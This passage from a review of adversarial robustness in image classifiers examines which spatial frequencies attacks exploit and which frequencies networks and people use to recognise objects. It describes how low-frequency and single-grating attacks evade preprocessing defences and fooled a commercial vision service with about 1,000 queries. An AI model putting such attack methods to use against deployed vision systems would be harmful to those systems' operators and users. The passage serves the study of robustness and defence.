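Yin and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found their energy spread evenly over all frequencies. They also describe these perturbations as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images are. This is consistent with an even spread because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, repeated this kind of analysis on several datasets. They ran PGD attacks on ResNet-18 networks and measured how strongly each frequency in the perturbation affected the network's highest class score. The strongest effects were at high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images.

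The team then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time and found that, on CIFAR-10, attacks on ordinary networks succeeded more often at high frequencies than at low ones. They also trained networks on images with part of the spectrum deleted at random. Deleting 90 per cent of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum cut accuracy by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Accuracy therefore depends much less on coarse structure in CIFAR-10 than in the other two datasets.

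Part of the contrast between the datasets could arise because "high" and "low" frequencies are defined relative to the pixel grid. The highest frequency in a CIFAR-10 picture, 16 cycles per image, is only a seventh of the Nyquist limit of a 224-pixel picture, so the same coarse pattern could count as high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in the other. However, Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and retraining the networks, so picture size does not seem to be the whole explanation.

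In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain 32-pixel pictures but have ten and a hundred classes respectively. They computed perturbations for the networks, filtered the perturbations by frequency and added what was left to the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage than an equally wide low-frequency part, while on CIFAR-100 the low-frequency part did more.

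Huang and colleagues also found that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the network. When they trained further networks on pictures filtered to keep only frequencies up to about 8 cycles per image, the perturbations against those networks moved towards low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the average spectrum of these perturbations showed a bright central square, the same shape as the filter. Krishnamachari and colleagues analysed gradients and similarly found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to vary with its dataset, training method and architecture.

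The frequencies that an attack appears to change most can depend on how finely the spectrum is divided. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets, which repeatedly split each band into a lower and an upper half. With one split, the high-frequency half of the image had changed most. With three splits, the upper part of a low-frequency band had changed most, and the highest band ranked third. They measured the similarity between the original and attacked images within each band. This similarity falls easily where the image has little energy, so it shows relative change, not where most of the perturbation's energy lies.

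These studies used networks trained on CIFAR or ImageNet images. Since the data and the training method both affect the spectrum of the perturbations, the results may not carry over to large models such as CLIP.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested whether coarse patterns can fool networks as well as fine noise by letting an attack change only the lowest-frequency components of the discrete cosine transform. In a 224-pixel image, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves one component in 64, with patterns of up to about 14 cycles per image.

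| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

When the attack was limited to a sixty-fourth of the components, it still always succeeded, and the mean squared change was only 2.5 times as large. For a linear classifier, that change is inversely proportional to the share of the weights' energy in the components the attacker can alter. If the energy were spread evenly, the change would have been 64 times as large. A factor of 2.5 corresponds to 40 per cent of the energy lying in 1.6 per cent of the components. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the attacked network was far more sensitive to a typical coarse component than to a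 typical fine one.

Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible. At 60 pixels per degree, 14 cycles per image is about 3.8 cycles per degree, which is close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. The perturbation is therefore hard to see because it is faint, with an RMS change of about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

Low frequencies are especially useful to an attacker who can see only the network's outputs and must search by trial and error. Random low-frequency noise changed a ResNet-50's prediction more often than random pixel noise of the same norm. Restricting one standard attack to low-frequency patterns cut the median number of queries it needed by a factor of four, to about 1,000. A similar number was enough to fool Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

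In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether restricting an attack to low frequencies helps only because it shrinks the search space. They restricted an ImageNet attack to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components. The low-frequency attack always did best of the four, but it did worse than an unrestricted attack against a network with no defence.

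Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network and the four leading defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the picture before passing it to that network. One defence removed noise with a trained filter, another smoothed the picture, and the others resized, shifted or rotated it. These steps added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, and the defended networks were about as vulnerable to them as undefended ones. The researchers suggest that training may rarely have included such perturbations, although they could also be inherently harder to defend against.

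On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Its success rate against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6 per cent with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 37.0 per cent with the lowest eight and 26.5 per cent with the lowest four. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, which have a much narrower range of frequencies than larger ones.

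Whether people can see these attacks depends on their strength. Sharma and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 16 of 255 steps and found that the coarse patterns were visible but did not change what the pictures appeared to show. Maiya and colleagues allowed changes of only 4 steps on ImageNet and judged low-frequency perturbations imperceptible. On a plain mid-grey field, those limits correspond to gratings of about 13 and 3 per cent contrast. People could see both at the frequencies they see best, but the detail of a photograph can hide the weaker one.

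### One grating that fools many pictures

Attacks usually compute a separate perturbation for each picture, but a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answers on many pictures. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* shows that this pattern can be as simple as one grating.

When a kernel slides over a picture whose edges wrap around, it changes only the strength and position of a grating. Each layer multiplies the strength of each grating by a fixed factor, so a stack of layers amplifies one frequency the most. In a linear convolutional network, the pattern that most disturbs the internal signals is therefore a single grating with a particular mixture of colours. When layers also shrink the picture, several gratings can become indistinguishable, and the most disruptive pattern is a combination of them.

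Real networks are not linear, so the pattern that disturbs their internal signals most may not be the one that changes the label most easily. The study therefore tested gratings directly, adding one frequency at a time to a batch of pictures and keeping the one that changed the most labels. An attacker can do this with only the labels the network outputs, without access to its weights.

A single grating that changed pixels by up to 10 of 255 steps altered about 40 per cent of answers across several architectures, and one of 20 steps altered about 70 per cent, counting changes to answers that were already wrong. On mid-grey, these gratings have about 8 and 16 per cent contrast, so they are visible as faint stripes. On ImageNet, the most effective frequencies were in the middle of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues found stronger gratings, with about 30 per cent contrast, that cut an ImageNet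 network's accuracy below 10 per cent, although people could still recognise the pictures.

### Small convolution kernels as a cause

In the two-feature example, the cause lies in the data. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose that architecture also matters. When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, a network's architecture influences which set training finds.

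They start from a theoretical result by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks with $L$ layers whose kernels are as wide as the picture. Among the solutions that fit the data, training favours those with a small value of

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of the network's overall weights. Keeping this quantity small means using few frequencies, but the result does not determine which ones. Networks with a separate weight for every pixel have no such preference.

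Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small kernels push the weights towards high frequencies. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a few pixels must span a broad range of frequencies. A three-pixel kernel therefore responds to a broad range, and stacking layers can strengthen the effect.

The principle explains why the weights spread across frequencies, but it does not by itself explain a preference for fine detail. A three-pixel blur also covers a broad range of frequencies, but it passes coarse structure best. The paper's measure of high-frequency energy is the share of energy outside a central low-frequency band, and an evenly spread spectrum would also increase that share.

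The experiments are stronger evidence. The team hid faint patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures, a different one for each class, at low, middle or high frequencies. They then trained linear networks with three hidden layers on these pictures. Without the hidden patterns, such networks reached roughly 36 to 41 per cent accuracy.

| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weight for every pixel | 100% | 46% | 41% |
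| Kernels as wide as the picture | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Small kernels, different at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Small kernels, shared across positions | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The hidden patterns had different strengths in the three bands, so only figures in the same column can be compared. Only the networks with small, shared kernels made full use of the middle- and high-frequency patterns. Small kernels alone were not enough, which shows that using the same kernel across the whole picture also matters.

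The attack spectra followed the same order. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations had higher frequencies for convolutional networks with small kernels than for the other architectures. The architectures did not differ on MNIST, where fine detail is of little use for recognising digits. Architecture therefore seems to affect how readily a network learns from fine detail, but only when that detail helps with the task.

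Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested vision transformers, training them on CIFAR-10 to about 80 per cent accuracy and comparing them with a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at a similar accuracy. The transformers' perturbations had more energy at low frequencies than the ResNet's, and larger patches lowered the frequencies further. The first layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every patch, much like a convolution. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

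Changing the architecture moved the perturbations to different parts of the spectrum but did not make the networks resistant to them. The attacks succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of pictures for every transformer and on every picture for the ResNet.

The link between weights and perturbations was also weaker than you would expect from the linear argument. The rank correlation between their spectra was 0.24 to 0.35 in linear networks and 0.28 to 0.50 in nonlinear ones. The researchers explain that an attack needs to exploit only some of the features a network uses. Their main attack also had an $\ell_\infty$ bound, so it followed the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign adds frequencies that the gradient does not contain.

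### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves perturbations towards low frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, perturbations against the ordinary network were spread evenly across the spectrum, while those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images. Adversarial training also makes networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise, which is consistent with this shift.

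Maiya and colleagues found the same shift on CIFAR-10, and low-frequency attacks became the more successful ones after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the perturbations were already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them there further. The training made these networks more robust at every frequency, including the low ones that Sharma and colleagues had found unprotected in the 2017 defences. Those defences may therefore have failed because of the particular training they used.

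Maiya and colleagues also trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks at a single frequency. Each network withstood attacks at its own training frequency, and those trained at middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies. The team contrasts this with Yin and colleagues' fog-noise experiment, but the two findings are compatible. Although the fog-noise network did worse in fog, it also became more robust to low-frequency gratings.

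Training against attacks that favoured low frequencies made ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as the share of high frequencies in the attacks decreased. Training protects best when it covers the frequencies where the network is vulnerable, which differ between datasets.

The individual units inside a network change as well. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared these units with cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. V1 is the first area of the cortex that processes signals from the eyes. They showed networks small patches of grating and recorded which frequency produced the strongest response in each unit. For each network, they used the layer that best predicted recordings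 from V1.

Many units in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks preferred the highest frequency tested, 56 cycles per image. Few V1 cells prefer frequencies that high. The adversarially trained networks had fewer of these high-frequency units and more that preferred about 3 cycles per degree. Adversarial training also raised the score for how closely the networks match V1, from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 gain is smaller than the variation between repeated simulations, which was almost 0.04.

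Across 40 networks, 26 ordinary and 14 trained for robustness, accuracy under attack correlated with this score at 0.54. Much of that correlation could reflect the difference between the two groups. The match also depends on the assumed size of the pictures. Kong and colleagues assumed a width of 6.4 degrees, which puts 56 cycles per image at 8.75 cycles per degree. At twice that width, the same units would respond most strongly to 4.4 cycles per degree.

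Kong and colleagues also measured how the variation in responses is distributed across patterns of joint activity. In a population of cells or units, a few patterns usually account for most of the variation, and each further pattern accounts for less. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, if this decline is too slow, with a power-law exponent below 1, tiny changes in a picture can cause very large changes in the responses. The exponent was about 1 in macaque V1 and well below 1 in the networks, though adversarial training raised it slightly. Across the 40 networks, the exponent's correlation with accuracy under attack was only 0.36, and this weak relationship disappeared under a different method of choosing the layer.

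The researchers suggest that the visual system resists small perturbations partly by ignoring high frequencies. Their data are consistent with this but do not test it, because adversarial training changes much more in a network than which frequencies it relies on. They also note that placing a model of V1 in front of a network helped only against small perturbations in earlier work, so just smoothing the input may not be enough.

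### Why removing high frequencies is a weak defence

Several early defences compressed pictures as JPEG files or blurred them to try to remove the perturbation. They had some initial success because an attacker who does not expect a filter may put much of the perturbation in frequencies the filter removes. Coarse patterns pass through, however, and attackers can use them once they expect a filter. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack got past both JPEG compression and a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels. Yin and colleagues explain such failures with their heat map, which showed that the ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies.

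A stricter test is to train a network to depend on coarse structure from the start. Huang and colleagues compared their low-pass networks with ordinary and adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, using a PGD attack that could change each pixel by 8 of 255 steps:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Only frequencies up to about 4 cycles per image | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
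| Low-pass pictures | 92.0% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The low-pass and the adversarially trained networks both relied mainly on low frequencies, but only the adversarially trained ones resisted the attack. The attack reduced the low-pass networks' accuracy to zero on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

This result differs from the two-feature example, where dropping the fine feature made the classifier five times harder to fool. That example has only one coarse feature, whereas the low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures have 256 components in each colour channel. The low-pass filter removes the faint features at high frequencies but leaves many at low frequencies, and an attacker can shift all the remaining components slightly so that the effects add up.

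Sharma and colleagues suggest that a network relying on low frequencies might resist imperceptible perturbations without adversarial training, because the low-frequency perturbations in their study were visible. Guo and colleagues' results make this doubtful for ordinary networks, because their low-frequency perturbations fooled a network on every picture with changes of only about 2 steps in 255.

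## The frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects

The spectrum of an attack shows which frequencies can fool a network, but the network may use different ones to recognise objects. Vision scientists use critical band masking to find the frequencies people rely on. They add noise to one frequency band at a time and measure how much it takes to prevent recognition. If a little noise in a band is enough, the observer was probably relying on that band. The test only requires the observer to name what is in the picture, so it works for networks too.

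### From tones to letters

The method comes from research on hearing. A tone is hard to hear in noise of similar frequency, but noise at distant frequencies makes little difference. In work published in 1940, Harvey Fletcher used this effect to identify the ear's channels, each of which passes only a limited range of frequencies.

Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli applied the method to letters in 1994. They found that people identify letters through a single band of frequencies about one octave wide, centred near 3 cycles per letter, although letters contain a much broader range (summarised in Young and Smithson, 2014, *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*). Solomon and Pelli also modelled an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the picture, and it used the low frequencies that people neglect. The lower limit of the band people use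 therefore seems to come from the visual system rather than from the letters.

In later experiments by Majaj and colleagues, people kept using the same channel when noise filled it, even though other frequencies were free of noise. The channel does depend on the size of the letters:

$$\frac{f_{\text{channel}}}{10}=\left(\frac{f_{\text{stroke}}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

Both frequencies are per degree of visual angle. The stroke frequency, $f_{\text{stroke}}$, is the average number of strokes that a horizontal line through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width. Doubling a letter's size halves its stroke frequency but lowers the channel frequency by a factor of only 1.6. Relative to a letter's size, people therefore use finer details to identify large letters than small ones. Blur also moves the channel: when Young and Smithson distorted letters in the way that imperfect eyes do, the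 most disruptive noise frequency fell by more than the loss of detail could explain.

### Recognising photographs through noise

Photographs vary far more than letters, so people might need a wider range of frequencies to recognise the objects in them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested this by having 14 people and 76 networks sort ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20 per cent of the original, which left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. The noise filled one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. It had four strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 for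 black to 1 for white. People had unlimited time to answer.

For each band, the researchers found the noise level that brought accuracy down to 50 per cent and turned it into a score. A band scored 4 if the weakest noise was enough, 3, 2 or 1 for each stronger level, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. They then fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

$$g(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

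Here $x$ is the number of octaves above the lowest band. The curve represents the observer's recognition channel, which is centred at $1.75\times2^{\mu}$ cycles per image. Its width at half the maximum height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$, or about $2.35\sigma$ octaves. The channel's peak noise sensitivity is $2^{A-4}$, which halves when an observer can tolerate twice as much noise at the peak.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and centred at 39.6. Earlier studies had found similar widths for letters and gratings, so the researchers call this channel a canonical feature of human object recognition.

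The width of 1.00 octave is less precise than it looks because it depends on two neighbouring bands. The fitted curve is at half its height in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image and almost zero in the other five. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves.

### Wider channels in networks

Subramanian and colleagues found that every network had a wider channel than people, from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They conclude that network channels are two to four times as wide as the human one. A network can therefore fail to recognise a picture because of low- or high-frequency noise that people tolerate.

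Their table of fitted curves doesn't match either end of that range. It implies these widths, and these lower edges, where the curve falls to half its height:

| Observer | Width in octaves | Lower edge in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 28 |
| EfficientNet trained with extra unlabelled pictures | 2.3 | 15 |
| ViT-B | 3.5 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained ($\varepsilon=0.25$) | 6.4 | 3 |

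The network trained with $\varepsilon=1$, described in the text as having the widest frequency band, is also on the paper's list of networks excluded for scoring below 50 per cent without any noise. These discrepancies don't change the main result, because every network in the table still has a band more than twice as wide as the one fitted to people.

The measurement is also coarse because each band has only five possible scores. Quite different networks can therefore have the same curve, as ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 do.

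A more serious problem is that the width depends partly on how well an observer tolerates noise in general. Suppose a network's scores rise by one point per octave to a peak of 4 and then fall at the same rate. At half height, this channel is 4 octaves wide. A second network that tolerates twice as much noise in every band scores one point lower, except where the score would fall below zero, so its peak is 3 and its width is 3 octaves. Its channel looks narrower even though the relative importance of the bands has not changed. People tolerate noise well, so this effect could explain some of the difference between people and networks.

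### The link with shape bias

Networks also differ from people in how they weigh shape against texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the object with that shape, counting only answers that name one of the two objects. People scored 0.96 or higher, while most of the 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

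Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues were surprised that three numbers from a noise test explained so much of the variation, because shape is a complicated property.

The correlation does not show that a narrow channel makes a network rely on shape. The most shape-biased networks were vision transformers and convolutional networks that were unusually large or trained on more data, and their architecture, size or training data could affect both shape bias and channel width. Adversarial training also increases shape bias, but it widens the channel.

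### Why adversarial training widens the channel

The effect of adversarial training on channel width does not fit easily with the idea that a narrow channel protects a network. In Subramanian and colleagues' table, weak adversarial training barely changed the width of a ResNet-50's channel or slightly reduced it, but stronger training widened it from about 4.5 octaves to 6.4. The networks became harder to attack as their channels moved further from the human one. Among the other networks, however, those with narrower channels tended to be more robust.

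The three channel properties together explained 66 per cent of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. This evidence is weakened by the small number of networks, which was at most ten, or seven if the three on the exclusion list were left out. Three random properties would on average explain a third of the variation among ten networks and half of it among seven. The link between width and robustness in these networks also disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a weaker, more commonly used attack. They think this attack was too weak to reveal differences between the networks.

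The finding that adversarial training widens the channel has held up better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the masking test on 48 differently trained ResNet-50 networks, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and all thousand classes. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast pictures even without noise, so a fixed threshold of 50 per cent accuracy makes every frequency band look critical. With that threshold, the fits gave these networks an absurd width of 11,295 octaves. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore looked for the noise level that halved each network's own accuracy on low-contrast pictures. The ordinary network's channel was then 5.67 octaves wide, and that of the network with the strongest $\ell_2$ adversarial training was 7.92.

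They also tested the same networks on low-pass filtered pictures. Their low-frequency score is accuracy on filtered pictures divided by accuracy on unfiltered ones, averaged over cut-offs from about 11 to 45 cycles per image. The ordinary network scored 0.63 and the adversarially trained one scored 0.78. The adversarially trained network therefore keeps more of its accuracy when only coarse structure is left, as Huang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, even though its channel is wider.

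The two results are compatible because filtering measures how much a network relies on a band, whereas masking measures how sensitive it is to noise there. A network that relies on coarse structure will do well on low-pass pictures, but coarse noise will also disturb it, which extends its channel to lower frequencies. The change looks larger on an octave scale, because going from 28 down to 1.75 cycles per image covers four octaves but less than a quarter of the frequencies up to the Nyquist limit.

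The fitted curves support this explanation. In Gavrikov and Keuper's data, the lower edge of the channel falls from about 8 cycles per image to 3. The upper edge moves from about 390 to 710, but both values are meaningless because they exceed the images' Nyquist limit of 112, and they arise only because a Gaussian curve has to be symmetrical. Converting peak sensitivity with the original formula gives the adversarially trained network about 1.7 times the ordinary network's noise tolerance at 112 cycles per image, but only about 0.6 times at 3.5. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks more resistant to fine noise and more sensitive to very coarse noise.

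### Filtering and masking disagree in people too

The choice of test also changes the apparent width of the human channel. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, measured it in three ways, with three of the researchers as the observers. For letters about 1.3 degrees high, they found:

| Test | Centre in cycles per letter | Width in octaves |
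|---|---|---|
| Filtered letters on a plain background | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| Filtered letters in unfiltered noise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unfiltered letters in filtered noise | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The channel was about three times as wide when the researchers filtered the noise as when they filtered letters on a plain background. For the largest letters, unfiltered noise raised the channel's centre frequency by a factor of 1.75, probably because it hid the letters' coarse structure and made the observers use finer detail. So a network's channel can be compared with a human one only if both were measured with the same test.

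### The channel in the brain

In the preprint *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to look for the source of the human channel. Ten people viewed ten low-contrast photographs with noise in the same seven bands, and viewed the noise alone. The researchers recorded responses along the visual pathway, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the ventral temporal cortex, which responds strongly to faces, objects and places.

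They measured two bands in each area. The noise-response band contains the frequencies at which noise alone produces a strong response. The recognition band contains the frequencies at which noise makes the researchers' program worse at guessing which photograph a person is viewing. The program guesses by comparing the brain's response with the brain's average response to each noise-free photograph.

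The noise-response band, the range of noise frequencies that a visual area responds to, widened from 2 octaves in V1 to 5 in the ventral temporal cortex and shifted towards lower frequencies. The recognition band, the range where noise affects how well an area's activity identifies a picture, stayed about 2 octaves wide in every area, centred near 19 cycles per image. The ventral temporal cortex therefore responds to noise at many frequencies that barely affect identification. Networks can similarly be sensitive to a band without relying on it.

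Tolerance of noise also increased along the pathway. Halving the program's accuracy took eight times as much noise power in the ventral temporal cortex as in V1. The researchers infer that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas reduce the effect of noise within it.

This study measured recognition only indirectly, because the participants were watching for colour changes at the centre of the screen, not naming objects. Each category also had only one photograph, so the program had to tell ten particular pictures apart but was never tested on a new bear or bicycle.

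The team also reanalysed the human answers from the 2023 experiment with a new definition of width. They found the frequency at which the least noise power halved accuracy, then the range of frequencies at which no more than twice that power did so. Unlike the earlier measure, this width stays the same if an observer becomes more tolerant of noise by the same factor in every band. The human channel came out 1.5 octaves wide instead of 1.00, and its centre moved down about an octave, from 39.6 cycles per image to close to the 19 found in the brain. The preprint's figure of about four octaves for a typical network still uses the old definition, so researchers would need to refit the networks' results with the new one to know how much wider their channels are.

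### Large models with narrow channels

The networks in the 2023 experiment were mostly small by later standards. In *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) applied the same masking test to more than 1,200 image models, including many versions of CLIP. Larger models tended to have narrower channels, as did models trained on ImageNet-22K, a collection with about 22,000 categories. From the trend with size, the researchers predicted that a model would need about 31 billion parameters to match the human channel width of one octave. But one version of BEiT-V2, a vision transformer with roughly a hundredth as many parameters, already had a channel narrower than one octave.

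They also measured average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Their results for several large vision transformers show how loosely accuracy follows width:

| Observer | Width in octaves | Accuracy on altered pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 73% | 0.96 |
| BEiT-V2, with ImageNet-22K | 0.83 | 76% | 0.56 |
| BEiT-V2, without ImageNet-22K | 2.11 | 73% | 0.54 |
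| BEiT, an earlier version | 2.56 | 49% | 0.44 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.89 | 69% | 0.57 |
| Standard vision transformer | 3.51 | 72% | 0.54 |
| OpenCLIP, trained further on ImageNet | 3.75 | 72% | 0.47 |

BEiT had a narrower channel than the standard transformer but was 23 points less accurate. Training OpenCLIP further on ImageNet widened its channel and made it more accurate. BEiT-V2 had a channel as wide as people's, but it still followed texture rather than shape in 44 per cent of the answers that count towards shape bias, whereas people did so in 4 per cent.

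Across all the models, narrower channels correlated with higher accuracy on altered pictures ($-0.4$). This corresponds to only 16 per cent of the variation, though Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues call the correlation strong. The correlation between channel width and shape bias was weaker, at 0.13. Some link between width and accuracy is to be expected even if frequency plays no special part, because a model that copes well with noise would tend to have both a higher accuracy and a narrower channel. Twelve of the 17 sets contain pictures degraded by noise, blur or similar changes, and the old measure of width also reflects general tolerance of noise.

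### Whether these measures predict accuracy elsewhere

Large collections of models differ in architecture, size and training data all at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a correlation. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided much of this by using only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet pictures without outside data. They compared shape bias, frequency scores and channel properties with accuracy on four kinds of test: ordinary pictures, corrupted or unusually difficult ones, sketches and other artistic versions, and adversarial attacks. Four of their networks show why no single measure was enough:

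| Training | Shape bias | Low-frequency score | Width in octaves | Unaltered pictures | Common corruptions | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.63 | 5.67 | 76% | 41% | 18% |
| Adversarial ($\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=5$) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 7.92 | 56% | 31% | 54% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 4.67 | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| Newer standard recipe | 0.17 | 0.66 | 3.92 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

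The adversarially trained network and the one trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which also alter the training pictures, both have a strong shape bias and a high low-frequency score. But the adversarially trained network handles common corruptions worse than the ordinary network, while the other handles them much better. The newer training recipe improved accuracy in all three tests without making the network rely more on shape.

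Across all 48 networks, those with higher low-frequency scores tended to resist adversarial attacks better, but the score had no meaningful correlation with the other kinds of accuracy. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Networks that could recognise a few high-pass filtered pictures tended to do better in every test except adversarial attacks, although even the best recognised only about 9 per cent of such pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some of this advantage could come from frequency shortcuts in the data, but think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same shortcuts.

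Channel width was a somewhat better predictor. Networks with narrower channels were generally more accurate on ordinary and corrupted pictures, while those with wider channels resisted attacks better. However, adversarially trained networks, which tend to have the widest channels, account for part of these trends. The centre of the channel did not predict accuracy or resistance to attacks.

The result for width also depends on details of the test. When Gavrikov and Keuper used the original procedure, with 16 categories and about 30 pictures for each kind of noise, they found no clear link between width and accuracy across all the networks. The widths from the two procedures did not correlate. Subramanian and colleagues had suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make the network more robust, but these measurements are too unstable to show whether it does. Testing this directly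 would require training networks to have narrower channels.

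## Whether trained networks develop human-like contrast sensitivity

Detecting that something is there is easier than recognising what it is. A driver in fog can see a dark patch on the road well before recognising it as a cow. The masking experiments tested recognition, whereas the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes how well an observer detects faint gratings.

Researchers have measured contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs) in hundreds of networks to see whether training produces a human-like curve. Some conclude that networks reproduce the human curve faithfully, while others conclude that none do. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define a detection threshold for a network, which cannot report whether a pattern is visible.

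### Why a network might have a CSF

The eye's optics and lateral inhibition shape the human contrast sensitivity function. A network has no lens or retina, and every pixel value reaches its first layer intact. If it is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, the difference must come from its training or architecture.

One possible cause is the statistics of photographs. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, take up a suggestion by Atick and colleagues, from about 1990, that human frequency sensitivity comes from enhancing the retinal image so that the brain can analyse it efficiently. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce a band-pass curve. Suppose that the power of a picture falls as $A/f^2$ with frequency $f$, and that noise adds the same power $N$ at every frequency. An efficient code would amplify the faint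 fine components, with a gain proportional to $f$, so that all frequencies make similar use of the available range. It would also weaken components that are mostly noise, by multiplying each one by the share of its power that comes from the picture. The combined gain is

$$g(f)\propto f\cdot\frac{A/f^2}{A/f^2+N}=\frac{f}{1+(f/f_0)^2},\qquad f_0=\sqrt{A/N}$$

The gain rises with frequency up to $f_0$, where picture and noise are equally strong, and then falls. More noise moves the peak to a lower frequency, as dim light does in human vision. The calculation does not depend on the anatomy of the eye, so a network that had to process noisy photographs efficiently might develop a similar curve.

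Training on photographs seems to produce at least one other human-like bias. People are most sensitive to small changes in orientation near the vertical and horizontal, which are also the most common orientations in natural scenes. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* found a similar pattern of sensitivity in networks trained on ImageNet.

The training task should matter too. Without noise, the gain in the calculation would keep rising with frequency, so a network trained only on clean pictures may never learn to suppress fine detail. Architecture may be a third influence, since kernels, pooling steps and patches all affect which frequencies a network passes on.

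### Early measurements

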